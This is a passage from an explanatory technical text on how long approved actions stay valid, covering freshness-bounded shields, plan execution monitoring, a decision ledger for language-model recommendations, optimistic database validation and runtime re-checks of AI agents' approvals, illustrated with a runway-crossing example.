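The *margin* is the distance between the present state and the point at which the acceptability condition fails. If the state keeps moving toward that point at its recent speed, the window is the margin divided by that speed. In the runway example, the aircraft is 120 s away and the limit is 55 s, so the margin is 65 s. The time to arrival falls by 1 s every second, so the window is 65 / 1 = 65 s, as before. If the aircraft is flying faster than expected and its estimated time to arrival has been falling by 1.3 s every second, the window shrinks to 50 s. Neither a fixed limit nor an average rate would account for this change in speed.

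Shraga and colleagues turn this idea into a program, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which checks the age of an approval before the action goes ahead. Its input is one measurement *z*, such as the share of messages that a network loses, with a limit θ. It needs no model of how the system works. At each step *t*, it calculates:

margin: mₜ = θ − zₜ if low values are acceptable, or zₜ − θ if high values are

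recent movement: vₜ = α × |zₜ − zₜ₋₁| + (1 − α) × vₜ₋₁

window: δₜ = min(δₘₐₓ, max(mₜ, 0) / max(vₜ, ε))

The movement *v* is a running average that gives more weight to recent changes. The researchers set α to 0.1, so the weight of a change halves about every 6.6 steps. The small constant ε keeps the window from becoming very large when the measurement stops changing, and δₘₐₓ caps the window. An approved action goes ahead if the margin is positive and the age, in whole steps, is no greater than the window rounded down. Otherwise the system uses its fallback.

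Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its messages, now loses 6%, and has recently moved by 0.4 percentage points per step. The margin is 4 points, so the window is 4 / 0.4 = 10 steps. The action can proceed on an approval that is 8 steps old, but not on one that is 11 steps old. The researchers convert a delay into steps by dividing it by the step length and rounding up. A 2 s delay with 0.25 s steps gives an age of 8 steps.

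#### Why it is not a guarantee

Suppose the designer knew that *z* could never move by more than *b* in one step. Then *z* could move by at most K × b in K steps, and the action would be certain to stay on the right side of the limit for those steps if K × b was no greater than the margin. Because this maximum is unknown, the shield uses an average of recent changes instead. This removes the guarantee, since a sudden change can exceed the average.

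The smoothing makes this worse after a calm period. If the network's losses have been moving by only 0.1 points per step and then jump from 3% to 6%, the new average change is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.39 points per step. Dividing the 4-point margin by this average gives a window of 10 steps, but if losses keep rising by 3 points per step, they pass the limit after two steps.

The formula can also be too cautious, because it uses the size of each change and ignores its direction. A network whose losses are falling quickly, away from the limit, gets a shorter window than one whose losses are steady. The formula also uses a single measurement to represent the whole acceptability condition. Tracking the aircraft's time to arrival, however carefully, can't reveal that a second vehicle is entering the runway.

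A designer could cover both threats by using the shorter of two windows. With the aircraft at its expected speed, the margin method gives 65 s, and the constant-rate method gives 53 s if a 90% chance is good enough, so the advice would expire after 53 s. If the aircraft speeds up, the margin method gives 50 s, so the advice would expire after 50 s instead.

### How the shield performed in simulations

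Shraga and colleagues tested the method in August 2026 on their five simulated systems. DeltaIoT is a network of small wireless devices that changes its radio settings to cope with interference. SimTune adjusts a simulator for dividing computing work between local machines and the cloud, and mRUBiS repairs faults in an online marketplace. SWITCH changes between image-recognition models as demand rises and falls, and SimDex assigns jobs to workers.

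The researchers replayed the recorded runs to retest each action up to ten steps later, and most of their comparisons use eight steps. After eight steps, the verdict had changed, in either direction, in 5.3% of cases in SimDex and 48.4% in DeltaIoT. In mRUBiS the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, while in SWITCH it stayed roughly flat. A step represents a different length of time in each simulator, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems by speed.

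To test the shield, the researchers ran each system at least 30 times with each method, using the same random conditions for every method. They used the acceptability test itself to approve actions, so every approved action was acceptable when it was selected. The table shows what percentage of the actions that each method let through had expired after eight steps. One simplified version of the shield used only the margin, and another used only the recent movement.

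| System | No age check | Full shield | Margin only | Movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.9 |
| SimTune | 24.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| mRUBiS | 13.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| SWITCH | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| SimDex | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The full shield cut the expiry rate from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8% across the five systems, and the reduction was statistically significant in each. Movement alone made almost no difference in three of them. Margin alone did better than the full shield, eliminating expired actions in all five systems, so the benefit of adding the movement term is unclear.

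The expiry rate does not show how many good actions a method blocks, so a method could reach 0% by refusing nearly everything. The researchers therefore compared the average reward, a score of how well the system did its job, but only in DeltaIoT at eight steps. The reward was −960 both without an age check and with the full shield, but fell to −1,050 with the margin alone. In this one case, the full shield removed the expired actions without lowering the average reward.

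A fixed deadline scored −1,200, the worst result, but the test is a limited guide to how one would perform in a working system. Every approval in the test was eight steps old, so a fixed deadline could only accept them all or reject them all, and the low score suggests that it rejected them. In a working system, where approvals vary in age, it would block only the old ones. The result does show that falling back every time can perform badly.

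How much harm the shield does also depends on the fallback. Keeping the last safe setting may do little harm in a wireless network, but an aircraft can't stay where it is while a controller reconsiders. Shraga and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not inherently safe, and they recommend reporting how often the fallback is used alongside the expiry rate.

The replay takes its later states from the recorded run, but a delayed or different action might have led to other states. The researchers call the method a relabeling audit for that reason. They did not test how sensitive the results are to the shield's settings. The study also involved no human operators and gave every approval the same fixed age, although human delays vary widely.

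The study also did not test the shield with a language model supplying the approvals, which is the use the researchers intend. When they examined four language models separately in DeltaIoT, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions each model approved were unacceptable eight steps later. These figures include both expiry and bad judgment, and an age check isn't designed to catch bad judgment, so nobody yet knows how many bad actions a language model and the shield together would let through.

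### Recording the window with the recommendation

The person or program that carries out the action needs to know when the window ends, whatever method produced it. Shraga and colleagues propose a *freshness contract*, in which each approval includes the action and the state that the approver checked, the observation time, a rule for when the approval expires or needs another check, and a fallback suited to the system. Current products and standards cover parts of this contract.

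Kelvin, software for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment, lets developers set an expiration time for a recommendation. Each recommendation can contain several changes to a machine's settings, along with the data behind them, and an engineer has to accept or reject all the changes together. *Recommendation*, a page of Kelvin's documentation, recommends setting an expiration time when carrying out the changes late could pose a risk. If the engineer has not responded by the expiration time, the system cancels the recommendation, and nobody can accept it after that.

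The expiration time is optional, and a recommendation without one stays valid indefinitely. A developer who forgets to set it therefore gets the most permissive behavior. It would be safer to require either an expiration time or an explicit statement that the advice has none.

The limit also applies to when the engineer responds, not when the changes are executed. After the engineer accepts, Kelvin creates the control changes, and a separate process writes them to the equipment. An engineer who accepts just before the deadline can therefore start changes that take effect after it, so the developer has to set the expiration time earlier than the end of the validity window. On the runway, the radio call and the driver's reaction take 11 s, so the deadline for the controller's decision should be 65 − 11 = 54 s after the observation.

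Expiry information can also get lost between systems made by different companies. The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body, publishes a standard for connecting tactical decision aids, which propose actions to military users, with other systems. On 8 June 2026, Simon Mettrick of the defense company BAE Systems reported that the standard offers no way to state a validity window for a recommendation. He wrote that this information could help the receiving system process and prioritize recommendations. OMG's list of unresolved issues, *Tactical Decision Aids Interface* (2026), still shows his report as open, with no update since he filed it. The list also includes an issue from 25 September 2026.

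Adding a field to the recommendation might not be enough. Mettrick also reported that a recommendation can include the action's probability of success, but that the plan published after someone accepts the recommendation omits it. If the standard handled a validity window the same way, the window would be lost on acceptance, just before the people carrying out the plan needed it.

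## Noticing changes after the recommendation is made

A validity window is a forecast made when the recommendation is selected. In the runway example the window is 65 s, but if a second vehicle drives onto the runway after 20 s, the advice expires 45 s early. A system that keeps taking in data while a recommendation is open can catch such a change, but it is hard to tell which of the many changes it detects matter to that recommendation. Researchers in AI planning call this *execution monitoring* and have worked on it since the early 1970s.

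### Testing only what the remaining plan needs

Some of the earliest work involved a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS planned the robot's actions, and a second program, PLANEX, supervised their execution. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a first version that executed only the part of the plan the task still required. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explained the method in full. STRIPS was too slow to make a new plan after every action, though doing so would have dealt with many surprises. It took more than 12 minutes to find a plan of seven actions from scratch.

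STRIPS describes each action by the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If a robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2, the plan is to go through the door into room 2 and then push the box into room 1.

Working backwards shows what this plan depends on. The push requires the robot and the box to be in room 2, with a door between the rooms. The first action moves the robot from room 1 to room 2, so the robot has to start in room 1 rather than room 2.

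| What remains of the plan | Conditions to test |
|---|---|
| Both actions | The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and a door connects the rooms |
| The push only | The robot is in room 2, the box is in room 2, and a door connects the rooms |
| Nothing | The box is in room 1 |

Fikes and colleagues store these conditions in a *triangle table*. Before each action, PLANEX works up from the bottom row until it finds one whose conditions all hold, and the robot carries out the next action in that row. If the box slips during the push and stays in room 2, the middle row still holds and the robot pushes again. If someone has already brought the box to room 1, the bottom row holds and the robot stops. If someone has moved the box to a room beyond room 2, no row holds and STRIPS has to plan again. Moving some other box has no effect, because no row has a condition about it. The robot's test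 environment took about 160 statements to describe, and a plan like this depends on only a handful.

The stored plan also leaves some details open, so fewer changes make it useless. If the robot finds a door locked, for example, PLANEX may be able to reuse the same plan with a route through another room.

The same reasoning applies to the runway. Suppose the vehicle has to cross it and then follow a taxiway to a hangar. While the vehicle waits at the stop line, the system should watch the approaching aircraft, other traffic on the runway and the taxiway on the far side. Once the vehicle is across, the system can stop watching the aircraft but should keep watching the taxiway, and at no point does it need to track closures on taxiways outside the route.

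STRIPS assumes that a fact stays true until an action changes it. That is reasonable for boxes but not for aircraft, which keep moving. The radio call and the driver's reaction take 11 s, so a system that checks the crossing just before the controller calls should require the aircraft to be at least 66 s away (55 + 11), not 55 s.

*Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) extends the backwards calculation to problems in which some facts follow from others by rule. After an unexpected change, its method looks for a stored set of conditions that the new state satisfies and resumes the plan from the corresponding point. Leaving out facts the plan doesn't need allows more states to satisfy each set.

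### No longer acceptable or no longer best

In *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, Fritz and McIlraith (2007) distinguish valid plans from optimal ones. A plan is *valid* if its remaining actions are possible and still lead to the goal. A valid plan is *optimal* if no other valid plan is better. Testing validity requires only the conditions of the current plan, but testing optimality also requires information about the alternatives, so the planner has to keep the ones it set aside.

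The program Monoplex stores a formula for the value of the current plan and one for each alternative, all written in terms of the situation at a given step. When the observed situation differs from the predicted one, Monoplex recalculates only the formulas that contain a changed fact.

They illustrate this with a shopper choosing between two markets. In an invented version with numbers, the trip to market 1 costs 10 and each item there costs 6, while the trip to market 2 costs 30 and each item costs 4:

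cost using market 1 = 10 + 6 × number of items

cost using market 2 = 30 + 4 × number of items

For 5 items, market 1 is cheaper, costing 40 against 50 at market 2. If the order grows to 8 items, market 1 is still cheaper, at 58 against 62, so the shopper can carry on. If it grows to 15, market 1 costs 100 and market 2 costs 90. The original plan would still get the shopping done, so it is acceptable but no longer best. The shopper doesn't need to recalculate when a price changes at a market that appears in neither formula.

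Fritz and McIlraith tested Monoplex on 2,574 cases of a larger shopping problem. In each case they made a plan and then changed the situation, either by multiplying a number by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 or by switching a fact between true and false. The plan became invalid in 105 cases (4%). Monoplex confirmed that it was still optimal in 1,785 (69%) and flagged it as possibly no longer optimal in the other 684 (27%). Full replanning showed that the original plan was still optimal in 340 of those 684 cases. A better plan existed in the other 344, more than three times the number of cases in which the plan became invalid.

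About half of the flags were false alarms. Monoplex compares the plan with unfinished alternatives, using optimistic estimates of what finishing them would take, so an alternative can look better than it turns out to be or never reach the goal. If Monoplex lets the plan continue, the plan is optimal, provided the software's model and its information about the current situation are correct. The check was on average 209 times as fast as replanning and slower in only 8 cases. The researchers chose the changes systematically, so the percentages don't show how often plans go wrong in practice.

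The distinction matters more when a person is carrying out the plan. The system has to withdraw advice that is no longer acceptable, but it can leave advice that is merely no longer best. Replacing advice takes up the person's time and attention, even without considering how people react to reversals. If the shopper is almost at market 1, a saving of 10 may not be worth turning round for. A sensible system would check continually that its advice is still acceptable, but would propose an alternative to acceptable advice only if the improvement outweighed the time and effort of switching.

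Watching the alternatives also means monitoring more facts. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (*Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, 1998) limit the number by monitoring only the facts behind the planner's choices so far. These include the facts behind options that the planner found but did not pursue, so it can respond if a rejected option becomes attractive.

Even a relevant fact may not be worth checking right now. If a driver will reach a jammed road in three hours, the jam may well clear by then, so a check in two hours would be more useful. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* weighs the resources each check takes against the chance that its result would change the plan. The calculation needs four inputs: how likely each condition is to fail, the penalty for attempting an action whose condition has failed, how good the best alternative would be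 at each point, and how the monitoring works. The drawback is that someone has to supply all these inputs before the plan begins.

### The decision ledger

These planning methods work when changes arrive as measurements of facts already in the plan. But news often arrives as text, which can overturn a decision without mentioning it. In the restaurant example from Merimi and colleagues, the notice of emergency works mentioned only the Gorran substation, which supplies the restaurant's district.

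In October 2026, the researchers published their solution, a *decision ledger*, which is a lasting record of decisions that are still open. Each entry contains the chosen option and its alternatives, the evidence for the choice, the time of the action, the deadline for revising it and a file of background facts. In the dinner example, the chosen restaurant is rated 4.6 and the alternative 4.2, the dinner is at 20:30 and the revision deadline is 19:00. The file contains 12 facts. One gives the district's local name, Chime Green, and another names the substation. The other ten, such as where a tram line gets its power, are irrelevant to someone walking to dinner.

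When the language model makes the decision, it also writes three to eight *watch conditions*, each describing an event that would stop the user's activity. Its instructions are to name everything the activity depends on, including alternative names and upstream suppliers, and to leave out anything the user doesn't need. For the dinner, the list should include a power failure at the Gorran substation but not a tram failure. The moment of decision is a good time to write the list because the model has the reasons for its choice and the background facts available.

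Search software then compares each new notice with the open entries and attaches it to the three that match best. The most successful version used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. This step does not use the language model. At the revision deadline, the model reads the entry and its attached notices in order of publication, then keeps or changes its choice. If no notices have arrived, the choice stands without another call to the model.

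Waiting until the deadline suits an assistant that can simply pick another restaurant. A notice that arrives at 14:00 has no effect until 19:00, and a person preparing to act would often want to know sooner. The ledger also can't respond to anything that happens between 19:00 and 20:30. Only a final test before the action could catch those changes.

### Separating delivery from judgment

A ledger can fail because the important notice never reaches the decision or because the model misreads the notices that do. Merimi and colleagues separate the two with an equation for the share of final decisions that are correct:

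A = (1 − π) × K + π × [ρ × S + (1 − ρ) × L]

- π is the share of decisions that should change.
- K is the probability that the model keeps a decision that should stand.
- ρ is the probability that a *decisive* notice, one that makes the chosen option wrong, reaches the decision it affects.
- S is the probability that the model switches when the decisive notice has arrived.
- L is the probability that it switches when a decision should change but that notice has not arrived.

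The L term covers right answers reached for the wrong reason. In the restaurant example, one search method failed to retrieve the substation notice, but a small model, Ministral 8B, switched anyway because of other news. Its answer was still correct because there were only two options.

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any system. It shows where accuracy is lost. The table compares narrow and broad monitoring for two invented models, assuming that half of all decisions should change and that both models always switch when decisive news arrives. When a decision should change but the decisive news has not arrived, the strong model never switches and the weak one switches 40% of the time.

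| Model and monitoring | Decisive news delivered | Sound decisions kept | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, narrow | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Strong, broad | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| Weak, narrow | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| Weak, broad | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |

Broad monitoring gives both models the same extra information, which improves the strong model's performance overall but worsens the weak model's, because for the weak model the distraction outweighs the benefit.

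### How well watch conditions deliver the news

Merimi and colleagues tested the ledger on synthetic decisions and news about topics such as restaurants, train journeys and purchases. The decisions took effect three hours to three days after the model made them, and no human operator took part. The results are therefore evidence of how such a system fails, but they don't measure how often it would fail in an airport or a hospital.

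| Test | Decisions | Should change | How decisive news refers to the choice | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | 110 | 60 | Names the option or something its evidence mentions | Qwen3-8B |
| STRESS | 75 | 48 | The same, with more misleading notices, some about places with similar names | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3-235B |
| INDIRECT | 128 | 64 | Half the time, uses another name or names something further up the chain | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B, Ministral 8B |

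The baseline is the models' accuracy without later news, which was 45.5% on DIRECT, 36.0% on STRESS and 50.0% on INDIRECT.

On STRESS, a keyword search using the decision's own text delivered all the decisive notices and raised accuracy to 97.3% for Claude, 98.7% for GPT and 85.3% for Qwen. Watch conditions brought no further improvement, because the news already named the option or something in its evidence.

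INDIRECT was harder. Searching with the decision text found only 37.5% of the notices that used another name and 12.5% of those that named something further up the chain. The table compares the main keyword methods with sending every notice to every open decision. A delivery is misleading if the notice is about something in the decision's background file that has no bearing on the user's activity. There were 96 possible misleading deliveries.

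| What the search uses | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading deliveries | Claude accuracy | Qwen3-235B accuracy | Ministral 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision text | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Decision text and full background | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Decision text and watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| No search, every notice sent | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

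Watch conditions delivered almost as much decisive news as the full background file, with 20 misleading deliveries compared with the file's 89. When a misleading delivery reached a decision that should stand, Claude's rate of needless switches rose from 9.4% to 14.0%, and Ministral's from 71.5% to 84.1%.

The contrast between 20 and 89 misleading deliveries overstates the advantage of watch conditions, though. The researchers planted six misleading facts in every background file, so a search of the whole file was bound to find them. They also sent each notice to three decisions. When they sent it only to the best match, searching the full background delivered 86% of decisive notices with 21 misleading deliveries. Watch conditions delivered 92% with about the same number.

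It is also uncertain whether watch conditions improve accuracy over the full background. Ministral did significantly better with watch conditions, but Claude did slightly worse, and the difference across all three models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The evidence that watch conditions improve accuracy over the decision text alone is much stronger (p = 0.001).

Claude wrote the watch conditions for all three models on INDIRECT. On DIRECT, the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote its own, and they delivered 78% of decisive notices, compared with 84% for a search that matched notices to the decision text by meaning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 62.7% with watch conditions and 71.8% with that search (p = 0.076). Watch conditions had less room to help on DIRECT, so this doesn't prove that small models write bad ones, but an organization that uses a small model should test the model's conditions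 before relying on them.

### Misjudging when a change takes effect

On INDIRECT, the three models switched in 91% to 100% of cases when they received a decisive notice for a decision. That range excludes a fourth model, Mistral 7B, which gave no valid answer to 5% to 26% of the prompts, depending on the search method. Even when it received only decisive notices, it switched on just 48.9% of the decisions it answered, so delivering a decisive notice is not enough for every model.

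The weaker models in the main comparison had the opposite problem and switched too readily. To isolate this problem, the researchers gave each model only the notices related to its decision, so search errors could not affect the results. The table shows how often the models kept decisions that should have stood. Each percentage comes from 16 decisions, so a single answer changes it by about 6 points.

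| Related news | Ministral 8B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that starts after the activity ends | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| A change that is over before the activity starts | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless news | 50% | 69% | 100% |
| A problem with a facility the user doesn't need | 25% | 62% | 100% |

The weaker models often reacted to the announcement of a change without working out whether it would be in effect at the time of the action. A power cut from 23:30 doesn't affect a dinner that ends at 22:30, for example, yet Ministral abandoned every decision of this kind. On DIRECT, Qwen3-8B abandoned 94% of them, although it was instructed to ignore changes that took effect only after the activity.

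*ProEvent* (2026), which tested assistants that act without being asked, found a similar difference between models. Qwen-3-32B made errors in reasoning about time and failed to match updates to the right events, while GPT-5.1 made neither kind of error. Most of Qwen's errors about time came from converting between dates and weekdays, which a calendar program does reliably.

Ordinary code can also compare a notice's start time with the end of the activity. On STRESS, Merimi and colleagues added a filter that discarded notices about changes starting after the activity ended. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 92.0%, but this net gain of five decisions could be chance (p = 0.12). Discarding notices about changes that ended before the activity started, the kind Qwen got wrong every time on INDIRECT, would take a second rule.

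### Catching more changes means more needless reversals

Sending each notice to more decisions delivers more of the decisive notices, but also more misleading ones. With watch conditions on INDIRECT, sending each notice to one decision delivered 46 of the 64 decisive notices and 5 misleading ones. Sending it to three delivered 59 decisive notices and 20 misleading ones. Going from three to five added only 3 more decisive notices and another 18 misleading ones, for totals of 62 and 38.

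How widely to send notices depends on how well the model or person can judge the notices they receive. When Merimi and colleagues sent every notice to every open decision on STRESS, GPT got all 75 decisions right, but Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 85.3% with the keyword search to 78.7%. The models also had to read about four times as much text.

The best setting also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but the accuracy equation weights all errors equally. Missing a second vehicle on the runway could cause a collision, while a needless withdrawal usually just makes the driver wait briefly. This favors broad monitoring, up to the point where false withdrawals make controllers stop paying attention. When someone is choosing between two acceptable restaurants, it may be better to interrupt them less and occasionally miss an improvement.

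A broader search still can't find a dependency that nobody recorded. If the background file had not linked the district to the substation, the notice would have looked irrelevant to the dinner. *PACMI* (2026), a method for managing the long-term memory of AI assistants, has the same limit. When new evidence replaces a stored fact, PACMI also marks the facts that depended on it, but it starts from a graph in which the dependencies are already labeled. It keeps outdated facts as history but doesn't let them support current decisions. That history would help an operator find out why a recommendation had changed.

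The ledger also accepts notices without checking them, so a false one could overturn a sound decision. Merimi and colleagues recommend checking sources and, for important decisions, asking the user to confirm the change. That confirmation takes time and must be finished before the revision deadline.

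## Checking again when the action is carried out

A validity window and the decision ledger can both miss a change that comes just before the action. Re-checking the acceptability condition against current data immediately before execution catches most such changes.

Suppose the aircraft in the runway example flies faster than expected, and its estimated arrival falls from 120 s to 105 s after the observation. The latest acceptable start then falls from 65 s to 105 − 55 = 50 s. A timer set to the old limit would still let a vehicle start at 52 s, but the vehicle would clear the runway at 77 s, with the aircraft 28 s away, 2 s short of the required buffer. A re-check using the new arrival estimate would stop the vehicle before it started.

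The radio call and the driver's reaction take 11 s, so the controller must give the order by 50 − 11 = 39 s. An order at 40 s is too late, even though the aircraft is still 65 s away. The re-check therefore has to test the state expected when the action takes effect.

### The procedure

1. At selection, the system records the action, the observation time, the facts the action depends on, the acceptability condition and the fallback. When a person approves the action, the system adds who approved it and what information that person had.
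2. Just before execution, the system reads the current value of each recorded fact and the time at which a sensor or person measured it.
3. It projects those values forward to the moment when the action will take effect.
4. It applies the acceptability condition to the projected values.
5. If the condition holds, the action goes ahead at once. If the condition fails, the system refuses the action and starts the fallback. If a value is missing, or something has changed that the condition doesn't cover, the system asks the person again.

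On the runway, position data are 4 s old when they reach the software. If the controller is about to give the order at 30 s, the newest reading is from 26 s and shows the aircraft 79 s away. The vehicle will start 15 s after that reading, when the aircraft is 64 s away, so the system allows the order. At 40 s, the newest reading is from 36 s and shows the aircraft 69 s away. The aircraft will be 54 s away when the vehicle starts, so the system refuses the order. A program that ignored the age of the reading would subtract only the 11 s between the order and the vehicle's start, calculate 58 s and allow the order.

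Checking when a value was measured also protects against a sensor that has stopped reporting. The sensor's last value stays the same, so a program that compares only values finds no change and allows the action.

### Validation in databases

Database engineers have a well-defined version of this procedure. A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that must leave the data consistent. Engineers traditionally protected transactions with locks, which stop other transactions from using the data until the first one finishes. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed letting transactions run without locks and checking for conflicts at the end. They called the approach optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare. For example, if two processes each keep picking one of *n* items at random, a lock is needed only about once every *n* transactions.

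Each transaction goes through up to three phases. In the read phase, the transaction writes only to private copies, and the database records the name of every item it reads. In the validation phase, the database checks whether any transaction that has finished since this one began changed an item that this one read. If none did, the database makes the private copies public in the write phase. Otherwise, it discards the copies and the transaction starts again.

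Suppose an account holds $100 and a transaction tries to withdraw $80. It begins when the database has counted 7 finished transactions, and it reads the $100 balance. Meanwhile, transaction 8 withdraws $50 and finishes. At validation, the database finds that transaction 8 changed the balance the first transaction had read, so the first transaction has to start again. This time it reads $50 and declines the withdrawal.

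Kung and Robinson also validate a query before returning its result, which resembles checking a recommendation before displaying it. Their database keeps only a limited history of changes, so a transaction that runs for a very long time fails validation if the records needed to check it are gone. A decision-support system could likewise refuse an action whenever it can't establish that the facts behind it still hold.

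#### Why nobody can lock the runway

The simplest version of the method validates and writes inside a *critical section*, a piece of code that only one transaction can run at a time. No other transaction can therefore change the data between validation and the write.

A controller can keep other vehicles off the runway for 11 s, which removes one source of change, but the aircraft keeps approaching. The database also registers every change because every write passes through it, whereas the runway system registers a change only when a sensor or a person reports it. A transaction that fails validation can restart because it has altered only its private copies, but nobody can restart a crossing from the middle of the runway. A physical system therefore needs a margin in place of the lock. The 15 s projection in the re-check is part of that margin, and it works only if the aircraft's speed stays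 close to the estimate.

A transaction can also fail validation repeatedly because others keep changing the same data. Kung and Robinson's remedy is to rerun it while holding the critical section, which amounts to locking the whole database. A vehicle at a busy airport can get stuck similarly, and the controller may eventually have to arrange a gap in the traffic for it.

### Which changes should void an approval

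In Kung and Robinson's method, a transaction must start again if any item it has read changes, even if the new value would lead to the same result. This is reasonable when restarting takes little work, but it would be useless on the runway. The aircraft's distance changes with every position report, so each recommendation would lapse before the controller had finished reading it.

When the acceptability condition already tests a quantity, the system only has to apply the test again. If a person judged something outside the condition and it later changes, the system should refer the change to that person. The table applies this to the runway, and each row starts from the original estimate of 120 s.

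| Change after the approval | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The arrival estimate falls to 110 s, and the controller is ready to give the order at 23 s | Proceed | The vehicle starts at 34 s, and the latest start is now 55 s |
| The arrival estimate falls to 105 s, and the controller is ready at 40 s | Refuse | The vehicle would start at 51 s, and the latest start is now 50 s |
| The airport raises the required buffer from 30 s to 45 s, and the controller is ready at 45 s | Refuse | The vehicle would start at 56 s, and the latest start is now 50 s |
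| A taxiway closes on the other side of the airport | Proceed | The crossing doesn't depend on it |
| The driver reports a problem with the brakes | Ask the controller | The condition assumes a normal vehicle |
| Another controller takes over | Ask the new controller | The approval was a colleague's judgment |

The change in the buffer is easy to overlook because nothing has happened on the runway. The system has to record which version of the rule it used and check whether that version still applies.

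### Tying an approval to recorded facts

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) applies validation at commit to business decisions made by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. These decisions can stay open for days. In one example, an agent may approve insurance payouts below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800, but a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. Paying on that approval would now break the rules, although it was valid when the agent gave it.

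Their design separates the *approval*, a decision by a person or an authorized agent, from the *allowance*, the controlling software's permission to go ahead. When the software grants an allowance, it stores every input to the decision, including the facts, the approver's authority and the versions of the rules. New information goes into a log that nobody can edit. If an entry changes one of the stored inputs, the allowance lapses and the software decides again. For the $7,200 claim, the software holds the payment and sends the case to a senior reviewer. Immediately before paying, the payment program must confirm that the allowance is still current.

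An allowance that has lapsed stays lapsed, even if the old value returns. Suppose a second vehicle enters the runway at 10 s and leaves at 20 s. Re-applying the acceptability condition at 23 s would let the crossing go ahead, but under this rule the controller would have to approve it again. The strict rule suits the insurance claim, because an estimate that jumps to $7,200 and back to $4,800 should probably be reviewed again. On the runway, a second approval would use up seconds to confirm what the sensors already show.

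#### The 42 scripted cases

To test the design, the researchers wrote 42 cases, each a sequence of events such as a new document, an approval or a proposed payment. Of these, 27 included specified failures and 15 had none. The researchers then ran every case, without a live agent, through their software and through a version that checks each proposal only once.

| Result | Checked once | Checked again before the action |
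|---|---|---|
| Approvals found to have lapsed later (of 15) | 0 | 15 |
| Actions with harmful effects (of 23 that the software should have stopped) | 15 | 1 |
| Sound cases held unnecessarily (of 15) | 0 | 1 |
| Proposals sent to a person (of 43) | 5 | 14 |

The software held 14 of the 15 affected actions before they went out. The remaining action was valid when the software released it, but the facts changed before the outside system had finished carrying it out, so the software had to compensate for the effect afterwards. The delay between release and completion is the same kind of gap as the 11 s between the controller's order and the vehicle's movement, and no check at release can remove it.

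The zeros in the first column follow from the design of the comparison, since software that never rechecks approvals can't detect that one has lapsed. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose a weak comparator, and that a system that tested the current rules before each action could catch many of the same changes. For example, checking the amount just before payment would have stopped the $7,200 claim. Their design also records which approval the action relies on and what evidence supported it, but they did not test whether this catches more than the simpler check.

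The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, so the results show that the software follows its specification, not how often approvals lapse in real businesses. Two of the four authors give email addresses at runctrl.ai, a name that closely matches the paper's subject, and the paper has no statement of interests. They may have a commercial interest, which is another reason to want an independent test against a stronger comparator.

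The extra protection also took up people's time, as the share of proposals sent to a person rose from 12% to 33%. The software held one sound case, in which the amount had changed but stayed within the same approval limit. Checking the new amount against that limit would have let the case through.

Ignoring irrelevant changes kept this burden from growing. In five more cases, the researchers added 10 to 20 irrelevant events after each approval. A version that treated every change as relevant repeated its decisions 74 times and needlessly voided five approvals, while the version that ignored irrelevant changes did neither. However, the researchers had listed the relevant facts themselves, so the test didn't cover dependencies that nobody recorded.

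#### What the guarantee requires

Bhadane and colleagues argue that their software never releases an irreversible action without a current allowance, provided that four assumptions hold:

- Every such action passes through the software.
- Every relevant event enters the log before a later action that depends on it.
- Nobody alters the stored records and rules.
- No new event can enter the log between the final check and the release of the action.

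An office can come close to meeting these conditions if all payments go through one program. On the runway, the second condition fails because a vehicle may start turning toward the stop line before the sensor report about it arrives. The software would then release an expired action even though it was working as specified.

The guarantee also doesn't prevent an action from happening twice. If a confirmation gets lost and the program tries again, both attempts may be valid and the customer may receive two payments. The researchers give each action a unique key so that the receiving system can recognize a repeat, but some outside systems may not support these keys.

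### What to do when the re-check fails

Refusing an action leaves the situation that prompted it unresolved, so the designer has to decide beforehand what happens instead. Each option can do harm in some circumstances.

| Fallback | On the runway | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The vehicle waits at the stop line | The vehicle is already on the runway |
| Cancel | The controller drops the crossing | The vehicle is a fire engine on its way to an emergency |
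| Return to a known safe state | The vehicle reverses off the runway | Reversing takes longer than the time left |
| Choose again | The system recommends crossing behind the aircraft | The new advice takes too long to produce and read |
| Hand over | The controller decides without a recommendation | The controller has too little time or information |

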